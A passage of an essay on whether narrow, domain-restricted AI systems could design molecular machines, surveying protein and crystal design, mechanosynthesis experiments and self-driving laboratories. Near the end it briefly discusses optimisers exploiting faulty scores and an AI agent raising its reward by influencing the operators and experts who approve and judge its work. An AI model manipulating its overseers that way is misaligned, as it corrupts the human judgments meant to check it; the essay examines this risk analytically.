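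Drexler's standard precedent is spaceflight. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) recounts that nobody in the early twentieth century could build large aerospace vehicles, but engineers understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that a multistage rocket could reach orbit.

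The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the central calculation in 1903:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass when the fuel is gone)

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air, and the exhaust of a fairly simple chemical engine leaves at about 3. A single-stage rocket would therefore need a mass ratio of e^(9.4/3), or about 23, so fuel would make up 96% of its mass. Nobody in 1903 could be sure of building tanks and engines that light. If three stages each provide a third of the speed, each needs a ratio of only about 2.8. That leaves more than a third of the mass at each stage for the structure and whatever it carries, so the conclusion that a rocket can reach orbit holds even if the engineer's weight estimates are quite wrong.

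*Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay on the same method, describes it as using mature science to make simple designs with conservative margins. It adds that new discoveries would not invalidate such designs, because they use only thoroughly tested theories. Engineers have another advantage over scientists in that they need only one design that works, rather than the one correct theory, and can discard every design whose behaviour is hard to predict.

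Design margins can greatly reduce errors at the molecular scale. Heat makes any molecular arm shake, and the typical distance it strays in one direction is √(kT/s), where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically strays 0.02 nanometres. If a part ends up in the wrong place whenever the arm strays more than 0.1 nanometres, errors happen about once in a million placements. Doubling the stiffness only reduces the typical distance to 0.014 nanometres, but it makes errors rarer than one in 200 billion. A designer who is unsure about the stiffness can aim for twice as much as the machine needs.

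In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong, and quoted Drexler's description of the method as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law". People can use the method to show that physics permits a machine, but not to work out how to make the first one. After Tsiolkovsky's calculation, engineers took another 54 years to put a satellite into orbit, and many of their rockets exploded during that time.

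### From a property to a structure

Inverse design starts from a desired property and searches for a structure that has it, whereas most science works from a structure to its properties. Chen, Christakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications*, put the number of possible carbon-based molecules above 10⁶⁰. A computer checking a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷, so the search has to be selective.

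The simplest way is to predict the properties of everything on a list and keep the best. A designer can also start with one structure, calculate which small changes would improve its score, make them, and repeat. Or a generative model, which produces new examples of the kind it was trained on, can propose structures that are likely to have the property. All of these depend on much the same conditions:

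- a simulator that is accurate, and cheap enough to run many thousands of times;
- a score that expresses what the designer wants;
- parts that can be designed separately;
- results that somebody can check by measurement.

The third condition matters because combinations multiply quickly. A machine with ten parts and 100 options for each has 10²⁰ possible versions. If the parts don't affect each other, a designer can find the best version by checking 1,000 options.

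### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months, but AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the amino acid sequence, usually in minutes.

It first searches databases for related proteins in other species and lines up their sequences. The comparison gives clues about which amino acids touch. For example, position 10 might usually carry a positive charge and position 50 a negative one, but in some species both charges are reversed. The two positions are probably next to each other, because a protein in which only one had changed would no longer hold together.

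The model then builds a table with an entry for every pair of positions and revises it many times. Each revision accounts for geometry. For example, if position 10 is close to 50, and 50 is close to 90, then 10 can't be far from 90. The last part of the model turns the table into coordinates for the atoms, and the whole process repeats several times with the previous answer as an extra input. AlphaFold 2 also estimates how accurate each part of its answer is. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was less than the width of an atom.

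AlphaFold learned how sequence relates to shape from examples that biologists had measured over about fifty years, and none of its steps simulates how a protein folds. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, called it the biggest success of AI in science up to then and asked how people can validate such a system. Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that AlphaFold gives no account of the principles behind its predictions. She adds that researchers take most of the predictions at face value and do experiments only much later, for example when they test a drug. This weakness is manageable for a restricted inventor, because a laboratory can measure any particular shape without understanding how the model arrived at it.

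In 2024 DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a system Yudkowsky had speculated about in 2021. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, but someone has to propose the molecules, so a designer would use it as a simulator.

### Designing new proteins

In 2023 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that don't exist in nature. The researchers trained it by taking known protein shapes, scattering their parts at random by varying amounts, and having the model restore them. To design a protein, the model starts with completely scattered parts and arranges them step by step into a plausible new shape. If the researchers want the new protein to stick to a certain virus protein, they hold the virus protein in place while the new shape forms against it.

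A second model then chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into the new shape. AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape from the sequence alone, and the researchers discard the design if the prediction differs much from the intended shape. They order DNA for the remaining designs, put it into bacteria, collect the protein the bacteria make, and measure whether it sticks to the target.

With the laboratory's earlier methods, researchers tested tens of thousands of designs for each target, and usually far fewer than 1% worked. With RFdiffusion, 19% worked across five targets. BindCraft, which another group published in 2025, starts from an arbitrary sequence and keeps making the changes that most improve the fit predicted by AlphaFold. Between 10% and 100% of its designs worked, depending on the target.

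Antibodies are harder to design because they bind with floppy loops. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery tested at most 20 designs against each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, and half the targets had at least one success. The same year, another model, BoltzGen, designed tight binders for six of nine targets that were unlike any protein whose bound structure biologists had measured. This suggests that these models can invent a binder without having seen a close relative of its target.

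Success in these experiments means that a protein binds to its target. A medicine also has to be safe and survive in the body, and a molecular machine needs many proteins that move in the right order. Still, once people have chosen a target, these specialised models produce proteins that did not exist before.

### New crystals, and whether anyone needs them

Designers of crystals usually check stability first, because a crystal that would turn into something else is no use. They compare its energy with that of other substances the same atoms could form. Suppose the elements A and B each have an energy of zero, and a known compound AB has −0.40 electronvolts per atom. The atoms in a proposed crystal, A₃B, could instead form a mixture of half pure A and half AB, with an energy of −0.20. If A₃B has an energy of −0.22, it counts as stable, but if it has −0.18, it would release energy by separating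 into the mixture.

DeepMind's GNoME, published in November 2023, applied this test on a huge scale. It generated candidates mostly by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network predicted their energies. The researchers then recalculated the energies of the promising ones with density functional theory, an approximate quantum method that uses the overall density of electrons instead of tracking each one. They added the results to the training data and repeated the process. Over successive rounds, the share of the network's selected structures that passed the quantum calculation rose from less than 6% to more than 80%.

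DeepMind reported 2.2 million crystal structures that were stable compared with those on earlier lists. About 380,000 of the new structures remained stable when also compared with each other. DeepMind's announcement called the findings equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals.

The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials. Some were ordered versions of crystals in which two elements are actually mixed at random over the same positions, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would use. The 736 matches are good evidence that the energies were often right. But GNoME scored materials only on stability, so there was no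 reason to expect the list to be full of useful ones.

Chen and colleagues describe Microsoft's MatterGen, from January 2025, as a diffusion model, like RFdiffusion, that turns noise into a crystal. Users can request particular chemistry, mechanical behaviour or electronic behaviour. In its main laboratory test, the team asked for a material with a bulk modulus, or resistance to being squeezed, of 200 gigapascals. They made one of the proposed crystals, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and measured 169 gigapascals, which was reasonably close. Its novelty is doubtful, however, because the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then argued that it was essentially a material first reported in 1972, which was also in MatterGen's training data.

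Chen and colleagues also note that calculation can identify candidates quickly, but making and testing them remains a bottleneck. For crystals, this is partly because knowing that a structure is stable doesn't tell you how to make it. Diamond exists even though it is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, and many structures that would be stable never form because the ingredients turn into something else first.

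### Detectors that nobody had drawn

Gravitational waves are slight distortions of space produced by events such as black hole collisions. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. When the light returns and recombines, its brightness depends on tiny differences between the arms' lengths. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a computer search for better arrangements of the lasers and mirrors.

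Ten mirrors and beam splitters can form more than 100 million layouts, each with its own range of distances and reflectivities. The researchers simulated a grid with so many components that a great many layouts are special cases of it, so they didn't have to go through the layouts one at a time. For example, making a mirror perfectly transparent is the same as removing it. They could then choose a layout by adjusting up to a few hundred numbers. Their program, Urania, ran 1,000 searches in parallel, used the better results as starting points for new searches, and deleted components that made no difference. The project took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 170 years on one processor.

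At least 50 of the designs were better in simulation than Voyager, a planned successor to LIGO's present detectors, even after the researchers optimised Voyager's settings for the same purpose. One was on average 4.1 times as sensitive to the waves that follow a collision of neutron stars. It could therefore detect these events 4.1 times as far away and, because volume grows with the cube of distance, observe nearly 70 times as many.

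The researchers then studied the best designs to find out why they worked. Most of those they examined sent laser light in from the sides of the arms, whereas LIGO splits one beam at the corner. A design for observing supernovae used light to push on ten-gram mirrors, which made the signal about 1,000 times stronger and the noise only slightly stronger. Krenn and colleagues regard this method as a new generalisation of a known technique.

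Some of Urania's designs also scored well because of faults in the scoring. The simulator tested each design at 100 frequencies. With fewer, the program found detectors that were extremely sensitive at the tested frequencies and poor in between. The main comparisons also left out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in mirror coatings. When the researchers calculated it, the designs with very short cavities had far too much, so they set a minimum cavity length of five metres and optimised those designs again. Nobody has built any of the designs, and Krenn and colleagues say that engineers still need to study how to control them and how much imperfection they would tolerate.

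Urania used no language model and contained nothing about people, so it is a clear case of a domain-restricted system producing ideas that experts had missed. Krenn and colleagues expect the same approach to work on other problems with an enormous number of possibilities, a reliable and fairly fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. For Urania, physicists had spent decades perfecting the simulator and knew exactly which frequencies they wanted.

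### How much testing a simulator leaves

Suppose 10 of a million candidate molecules would work, and a predictor recognises 90% of the good ones but wrongly passes 1% of the rest. Even at those rates, only 9 of the roughly 10,000 molecules it passes would work. A laboratory that tests them in random order would need about 1,000 tests, on average, to find the first one that works.

| Bad designs wrongly passed | Designs left to test | Average tests until the first success |
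|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| 0.01% | about 110 | 11 |

Recognising all 10 good designs would only reduce the average number of tests from about 1,000 to 910 at a 1% false-positive rate. Nearly all the benefit comes from rejecting more of the bad designs. At one test a day, the laboratory would need almost three years at the 1% rate and less than two weeks at 0.01%. Protein designers can work with a mediocre predictor because they can test thousands of proteins at once. Someone who builds with single atoms can't run that many tests at once, and so needs a better predictor.

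Wide margins improve these numbers. Suppose the designers accept only molecules whose predicted performance is double what they need, and this rule keeps 30% of the good ones and 0.001% of the bad. That leaves 13 designs, 3 of them good, so finding the first good one takes three or four tests on average. The rule rejects most of the good designs, which doesn't matter if one is enough.

A second predictor can also help, as when AlphaFold is used to check RFdiffusion's designs, but only if it makes different mistakes. Two models trained on the same measurements may well be wrong about the same unusual molecule. A powerful search makes such errors more of a problem because it selects the highest-scoring designs, which are often ones the simulator overrates. Urania's detectors with their narrow peaks are an example.

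### What *Nanosystems* calculated

Drexler's 1992 book describes factories in which molecular machines press reactive molecules together in chosen positions, a process called mechanosynthesis. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) lists the performance Drexler calculated. The machines would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, and each would carry out more than a million operations a second. Together they could assemble a kilogram of product in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). Computers made this way would execute 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt.

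A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A machine performing a million operations per second completes 10¹⁰ operations in 10,000 seconds, so if each operation placed one atom, the factory would need about five million billion machines. People could get that many only by having machines build more machines. The calculations therefore describe an industry that already exists and are much less informative about its first machine. The book ends with a chapter on possible paths, but it doesn't work out a series of experiments starting from the tools of its time.

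Rintamaki, who was trying to start such experiments himself, thought the mathematics worked well enough to be interesting even if the real machines turned out slower or weaker. He noted that researchers had published only a few relevant experiments. He divided the remaining work into four steps: a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object big enough to see. The assembler arm in the book has about four million atoms. When Open Philanthropy looked into the subject, Drexler told its staff that the technology does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object.

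The best-known scientific critic was Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. Rintamaki summarises two objections that Smalley raised in 2001. Smalley argued that the machines' "fingers" would be too fat, because there isn't room for the ten or so atoms needed to control a reaction. He also argued that the fingers would be too sticky to release an atom where the builder wanted it. Drexler replied that a reaction needs far fewer atoms close together than Smalley assumed, and that experimenters had already placed single atoms.

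### Diamond in simulation and in the laboratory

In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists who followed Drexler's work, began collaborating to build such a factory out of diamond-like material. They hoped to have commercial versions by 2030. One of the first tasks was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. They designed a tool that held the pair with two germanium atoms, and simulated pressing the tool against the surface and pulling it away.

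In one set of simulations, the tool took the carbon away again four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time. The theorists also found that two of the tools would fuse if they touched. No one could check which simulation was right, because the experiments failed at a much earlier stage. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months trying to work with diamond, obtained only a few blurred images of the surface, and then switched to silicon. Experimenters can often repair a damaged microscope tip on the silicon itself, but with diamond they had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there, and move it back.

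A computational physicist who reviewed this history in 2023 guessed that factories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, and that any that were built would probably use some other material. The physicist argued that AI would not remove the need for experiments, because exact quantum calculations require an impossible amount of computation and the feasible ones are approximate. If a method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, doubling the electrons makes the calculation take 8 times as long. For some of the more accurate methods, the time grows with the seventh power, so doubling the electrons makes it take 128 times as long.

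Parts that only slide, turn or push take much less computation to simulate, because no chemical bonds form or break and simpler models are good enough. An AI could therefore design a molecular gear by search, under nearly the same conditions that let Urania design detectors. The reactions that would build the gear are harder to simulate, because a small error in a calculated energy can change the prediction of whether an atom stays on the surface or leaves with the tool.

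Defenders of AI's prospects reasonably replied that a designer only has to find a few reactions that are easy to predict, as exploratory engineering recommends, and doesn't have to predict every reaction. Nobody knows whether there are enough easily predicted reactions to build a whole machine.

### Placing carbon atoms in 2026

In May and June 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, reported the first results of this kind that bear directly on the dispute. Its researchers invert the usual microscope arrangement by standing tall molecules on a silicon wafer and lowering a flat-tipped silicon chip over them. Each molecule can be used both to image the tip and to add or remove atoms from it.

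*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a tool carried a pair of carbon atoms on a germanium atom. When the tool touched the bare silicon, the carbon bonded to the surface, and when the tool withdrew, some bond had to break. The calculated strengths of the bonds on either side of the carbon pair were 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, a difference too small for the researchers' model to predict the outcome reliably. The tool left the carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and often it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

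The researchers then made a tool for removing silicon. They replaced the germanium with carbon, which raised the strength of the tool's own bond to 5.488 electronvolts, and they shortened the legs that hold the molecule upright. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, as its designers expected. Its margin was ten times as large as that of the first tool, whose margin was so small that its results were close to random.

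Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used the germanium tool to add pairs of carbon atoms to silicon. To control the placement, they covered the silicon with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and removed two hydrogen atoms at each target site. The carbon pairs landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team drew an X with 18 carbon atoms and joined pairs into chains of four, a structure that nobody had reported before. The later steps succeeded 84% to 97% of the time.

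Smalley's sticky fingers problem therefore turned out to depend on design, since a tool can hold on or let go depending on its bonds and the surface. The 2023 review's remark that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard is also out of date, though the company placed them on silicon, not diamond. The work is still far from producing a machine. Most of it is done at 4 degrees above absolute zero, and each tool molecule delivers one pair. At a 93% success rate per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 1 in 1,400. An even chance of building a four-million-atom arm without a mistake would require an error rate of about one in six million, unless the builders could find and repair errors. Blue and colleagues have begun to work on repair by removing stray silicon atoms.

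### Proteins as the first machines

Drexler always expected people to begin with something softer than diamond. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins to serve as the first molecular machines and help build better ones. Protein design remained very difficult for the next forty years. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AlphaFold and diffusion models have removed this obstacle. He still describes a long chain of developments, with several more generations of materials and devices after the proteins. He expects design to be the bottleneck again, and AI to determine how fast development proceeds.

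The success rates for protein binders support the first part of this, but the second part is less certain. Proteins work in water and are flexible, and no one has shown how to get from them to the stiff machines in *Nanosystems*. In the work on diamond and silicon, researchers spent much of their time preparing surfaces, repairing tips and finding out what had happened. A better design program would not have done any of this for them. Drexler himself now treats nanotechnology as secondary, because he thinks more ordinary advances in robotics, production and automated research would have broadly similar consequences.

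### Where the samples come from

Mechanosynthesis has no dataset comparable to AlphaFold's store of measured proteins. The main series of experiments by Cowie and colleagues consists of 351 attempts at four reactions. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this kind of shortage in 2021, and Yudkowsky argued that a second AI could not supply the missing samples.

The systems described above show when this is true. GNoME generated most of its own training data, which was possible because density functional theory gives usable results for crystals with a manageable amount of computation. DeepMind also used an early version of AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins that nobody had measured. It then trained the final model on the most confident predictions together with measured structures, which improved the model's accuracy. Artificial data can therefore extend a large set of measurements,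 or replace measurements if it comes from a good simulator.

The reactions that would build a nanosystem have neither yet. An AI could still help by choosing which reactions to try, so that the first few thousand measurements are as informative as possible. But a person or machine has to make those measurements in a laboratory.

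## Planning and running experiments

An AI designing molecular machines will eventually need measurements that nobody has made. People could make them and give the AI the results, or the AI could decide which ones to make. Letting the AI decide would probably be faster, but Yudkowsky counted that kind of work among the reasons science is more dangerous than mathematics.

### Data the AI did not cause

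On 5 September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how much science an AI could do without acting on the world. Yudkowsky said that thinking up an experiment is a form of planning, because a scientist has to search for a set-up whose results depend on which hypothesis is true. The scientist works back from a wanted result to an action, as the designer of a fuse does.

Ngo thought that a file of recent results from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was very different from what a body sees and hears as it moves around. He thought the data used to train an AI scientist might be closer to such files than to a body's experience, though he did not claim that people could train one on the files alone. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI that only analysed observations it had no part in causing would be more dangerous than a mathematical one but perhaps less dangerous than an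 active scientist. However, he thought training might still produce an active scientist if that happened to be a simple way to do the analysis. He also knew of no pivotal act that consisted of studying data from a collider the AI had neither built nor run.

Ngo doubted that an AI would become an active scientist by accident. He said that nearly every organism has some deeply built-in model of itself, but he expected training to produce one in an AI only under strong pressure. He also said that good science requires much less influence over the world than running a company does.

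Existing data often aren't enough to answer a new question, however well an AI analyses them. Suppose a battery company's records show that cells made on humid days fail sooner. If the humid days were also the hot ones, an AI can't separate the effects of humidity and heat using the records alone. A chemist can do so by making one dry batch on a hot day. If the AI is limited to analysing existing records, either people have to think of that test or the AI has to suggest it, which would mean starting to plan experiments.

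### What a test is worth

The value of information is the average gain from learning something before making a decision. Suppose the company's chemists find a crust on an electrode and think that water and traces of copper are equally likely causes. They can afford to remove only one, and removing the right one would save $100,000. If they guess, they save $50,000 on average. A test that identifies the cause 90% of the time raises the average to $90,000, so it is worth up to $40,000. A test that is right 60% of the time is worth up to $10,000.

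Scientists can also measure how much a test reduces their uncertainty, whatever the answer is worth to them. One common measure, which Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven active learning approaches for accelerating materials discovery*, include in their review, is entropy:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over the possible answers

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Two equally likely causes give an entropy of 1 bit. If the better test points to water, the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the test has yielded about 0.53 bits. The weaker test leaves 0.97 bits, so it yields only about 0.03. To be right 90% of the time with the weaker test, the chemists would have to repeat it about 40 times and go with the majority result, which works only if the errors are independent.

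A program can do this arithmetic without knowing anything about people. But somebody first has to think of copper as a possible cause and work out what each test would show if copper were the cause. An AI that only compares tests on a list needs much less understanding than one that writes the list.

### How software chooses the next test

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. *Self-Driving Laboratories for Development of New Functional Materials and Optimizing Known Reactions* describes one called Ada, which makes thin films for solar cells. Its robots mix an ink, spread it into a film by spinning, and heat the film. They photograph the film and measure how it absorbs light and conducts electricity. Software then calculates a score for how easily positive charges move through the film and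 chooses the next recipe.

Ada makes that choice by Bayesian optimisation, a method with three parts. A statistical model predicts the result of every recipe the laboratory hasn't tried. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, which is usually more for recipes unlike those already tested. Finally, a rule combines the two numbers to pick the next test. One of the rules in Chen, Wan and colleagues' review is:

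priority = predicted result + κ × uncertainty

The laboratory's owners choose κ, and each recipe's priority is its predicted result plus κ times its uncertainty. A higher κ leads the robots to try more unfamiliar recipes. Suppose recipe A resembles earlier ones, with a predicted result of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, while recipe B is unfamiliar, with a prediction of 8 and an uncertainty of 3. If κ is 2, their priorities are 12 and 14, so the robots make B. If κ is 0.5, the priorities are 10.5 and 9.5, so they make A. If B turns out badly, the model's predictions for similar recipes fall, and so do their uncertainties. Other rules select the recipe with the best chance of beating the record so far, or the one with the largest expected improvement.

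The method searches only a space that people have defined in advance, so it never tries an ingredient they left out. In its usual form, it also looks only one round ahead. If an operator cancels a test, the program has one fewer result, and nothing rewards it for working around the operator. A careless laboratory could still teach it about people. For example, if the laboratory recorded every cancelled test as a score of zero, the model would learn to predict which recipes the operators cancel.

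Bayesian optimisation fits Yudkowsky's description of a less dangerous kind of causal reasoning, confined to one preprogrammed subject. It plans experiments, which he said active science must do, but a planner that can only adjust ten settings in a film recipe poses no threat. The risk grows as the software controls more choices and its score depends on more factors.

### Robots that adjust recipes

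In 2020 Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool reported a robot that moved around a laboratory and used its equipment much as a chemist would, searching for a better mixture for producing hydrogen from water with light. According to *Progress of Artificial Intelligence in Drug Synthesis and Prospect of Its Application*, the robot was about 1.75 metres tall, weighed about 430 kilograms and could work for 21.6 hours on one charge. The researchers had rebuilt the laboratory around it, with eight workstations for tasks such as weighing powders and measuring gas.

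*Halide Perovskites for Photoelectrochemical Water Splitting and CO2 Reduction* describes a robot that did 688 experiments in eight days, varying ten quantities, and found mixtures six times as active as the original ones. Testing every combination of just three levels of each quantity would have taken 59,049 experiments, or almost two years at the same pace. Bayesian optimisation saved most of that time. But people had decided that hydrogen was worth making, picked the ten quantities and built the workstations.

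A robot in Japan used the same method to grow retinal cells from stem cells, testing 143 of about 200 million possible sets of conditions in 111 days. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* reports an 88% improvement over the best earlier manual cultures, judged by the cells' pigmentation. The robot completed little more than one test a day, compared with 86 for the one in Liverpool, because cells take weeks to develop. Another system, SPINBOT, used the method to vary ten settings in preparing solar cells and reached efficiencies above 23%, according to *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*.

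*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes Coscientist, a system that used a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. Coscientist could search the internet and equipment manuals, run code and operate laboratory machines. In its main physical test, the researchers asked it to run two well-known reactions that use palladium to join carbon atoms. It looked up the conditions, chose suitable chemicals from those supplied and wrote instructions for a robot that dispenses liquids. When its instructions for the heater failed, it read the manual and corrected them. People moved the plates between machines. An analysis found the products of both reactions.

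Coscientist had more decisions to make than the Liverpool robot, whose task researchers had reduced to choosing ten numbers. But the chemistry was already in textbooks, and when Coscientist optimised reactions, it looked up results that other chemists had already measured instead of having the experiments run again.

### Whether A-Lab made new materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make crystals that had been predicted but not made. In 2023 its developers reported that it had tried 58 targets and made 41 new compounds in 17 days of continuous work. The targets came from calculations like those behind GNoME. Software trained on published papers proposed which powders to mix and how hot to bake them, and robots did the mixing and baking. If a recipe failed, the software chose another based on what had formed.

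A-Lab's developers did not think optimisation alone would be enough. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* says that human researchers rely on extensive background knowledge, and that an autonomous laboratory needs encoded knowledge of its subject and access to varied data. All the knowledge the developers added was about chemistry, so A-Lab is a fairly good example of a domain-restricted experimenter.

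Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues argued that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off a powder in a pattern that depends on how the atoms are arranged. The critics thought that its automatic reading of these patterns was unreliable and that the predictions had ignored disorder, in which atoms of different elements are mixed at random over the same positions. For example, a predicted crystal might have iron and chromium atoms in separate, regular positions, but in the real powder they could be mixed, as they are in a compound chemists already know. Iron and chromium scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two arrangements produce very similar patterns.

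In *Author Correction*, the developers, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, later clarified that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding 4 inconclusive. This changed the result from 41 of 58 targets to 36 of 57. The success rate for making predicted compounds is still high, but the result is no longer evidence that A-Lab discovered dozens of new materials.

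Others have had the same trouble since. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) recounts that Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 compounds from a database, six of which had apparently already been reported. It also describes attempts to make 34 predicted materials by melting their ingredients together with an electric arc, and concludes that current predictions have important limitations. It adds that judging disorder from powder diffraction requires fitting both an ordered and a disordered model to the data. A narrow program can do that fitting, but only if someone has told it that disorder is possible.

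### Language models in the laboratory, 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent results come from general language models that propose what to test. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* discusses two such systems, both described in *Nature* in 2026: Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Each took hours to do reading, hypothesis-forming and data analysis that usually take a team weeks or months.

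FutureHouse asked Robin for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and listed existing drugs that might do so. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the results. It then proposed measuring which genes one of the drugs switched on, and the measurements pointed to a possible mechanism. In a further round, Robin found a stronger candidate, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma. Nobody had previously suggested ripasudil for this disease, but success in a dish is far from a treatment for patients. Co-Scientist's proposals included existing drugs that might work against a type of leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells when people tested them.

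In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a far more automated experiment. They connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making protein without living cells. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell to 40% below the previous best. People chose the goal and the test protein, and the rest of their work was mostly keeping the machines supplied and running.

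| System | Goal, set by people | Search space | Apparatus | What the software chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool robot (2020) | More hydrogen | Ten quantities people picked | Mobile robot, eight workstations | Amounts |
| Coscientist (2023) | Two named reactions | Published methods, supplied chemicals | Liquid-handling robot | Chemicals, procedure and code |
| A-Lab (2023) | Make listed crystals | Known powders and temperatures | Robots, furnaces, X-ray instrument | Recipes |
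| Robin (2025–26) | Treat one eye disease | Published biology, existing drugs | Ordinary equipment used by people | Hypotheses, drugs and follow-up test |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo (2026) | Cheaper protein | Mixtures of available ingredients | Robotic laboratory | Mixtures |

Robin had the most freedom to choose what to investigate, though people did its laboratory work. GPT-5 had the most powerful equipment but used it for a job closer to adjusting a recipe. In catalysis, most studies that use language models are still demonstrations on constrained tasks, with carefully chosen tools and much human oversight, according to *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*.

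### Settings, hypotheses and instruments

Tuning the settings of a known process is the easiest of these jobs for narrow software, as the robots in Liverpool and Japan showed. Choosing between hypotheses is harder, but narrow software was doing it long before GPT-4. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the field back to "robot scientists" that selected tests to tell hypotheses apart. In 2004 Ross King's group in Wales reported one that worked out what certain yeast genes do. It used a logical model of the yeast's chemistry and weighed each test's cost against how many hypotheses the test would probably eliminate. Reaching the same accuracy cost three times as much when always choosing the cheapest test, and a hundred times as much when choosing at random. A successor called Adam proposed which genes carry the instructions for certain enzymes, and tested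 its proposals itself.

Adam formed hypotheses and planned experiments to test them, although it had no information about people beyond what its data implied. But every hypothesis was that a particular gene codes for a particular enzyme. Adam couldn't have concluded that enzymes were the wrong thing to study, and Yudkowsky considered that kind of step necessary for inventing nanotechnology.

Narrow software has also designed experimental apparatus. Urania's gravitational-wave detectors exist only in simulation, but people have built a design by Melvin, an earlier program by Mario Krenn. Melvin searched simulated arrangements of lasers, crystals and mirrors for ones that would put photons into a desired quantum state. In 2018 physicists in Vienna used one of its arrangements, made entirely of familiar components, to link three photons in a way no one had managed before. By contrast, people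 designed the tools that placed carbon atoms on silicon in 2026, and also thought of inverting the usual microscope arrangement.

Narrow software has tuned settings, chosen hypotheses and designed instruments, always from a list of parts or statements that people had written down for it. A restricted inventor could do a lot of useful work this way if its owners kept extending the list, but they would have to notice when the list was limiting it.

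They would also have to work out why an experiment failed. Xu and colleagues point out that a change in a measurement can come from the sample, from drift in the equipment or from the measuring process. If the lamp in a hydrogen experiment slowly dimmed every afternoon, the software would rate the recipes it tested then as worse. A chemist might notice the pattern and retest a standard mixture, but the software would do so only if its model allowed for the lamp dimming.

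Some researchers want to deal with these gaps by having AI run the whole research process. In *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained for isolated tasks are not enough, and favour agents that pursue long-term goals and learn from experiments. They suggest training everything, from the language model to the choice of experiments, on a single reward for finding and confirming new, useful materials. Xu and colleagues explain that with a single reward, a badly chosen experiment and a badly executed one both lower the score, so nobody can tell from the score which to fix.

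Such a reward would also make an AI harder to restrict, because the AI could increase its reward by influencing the operators who approve tests and the experts who judge whether a material is useful.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

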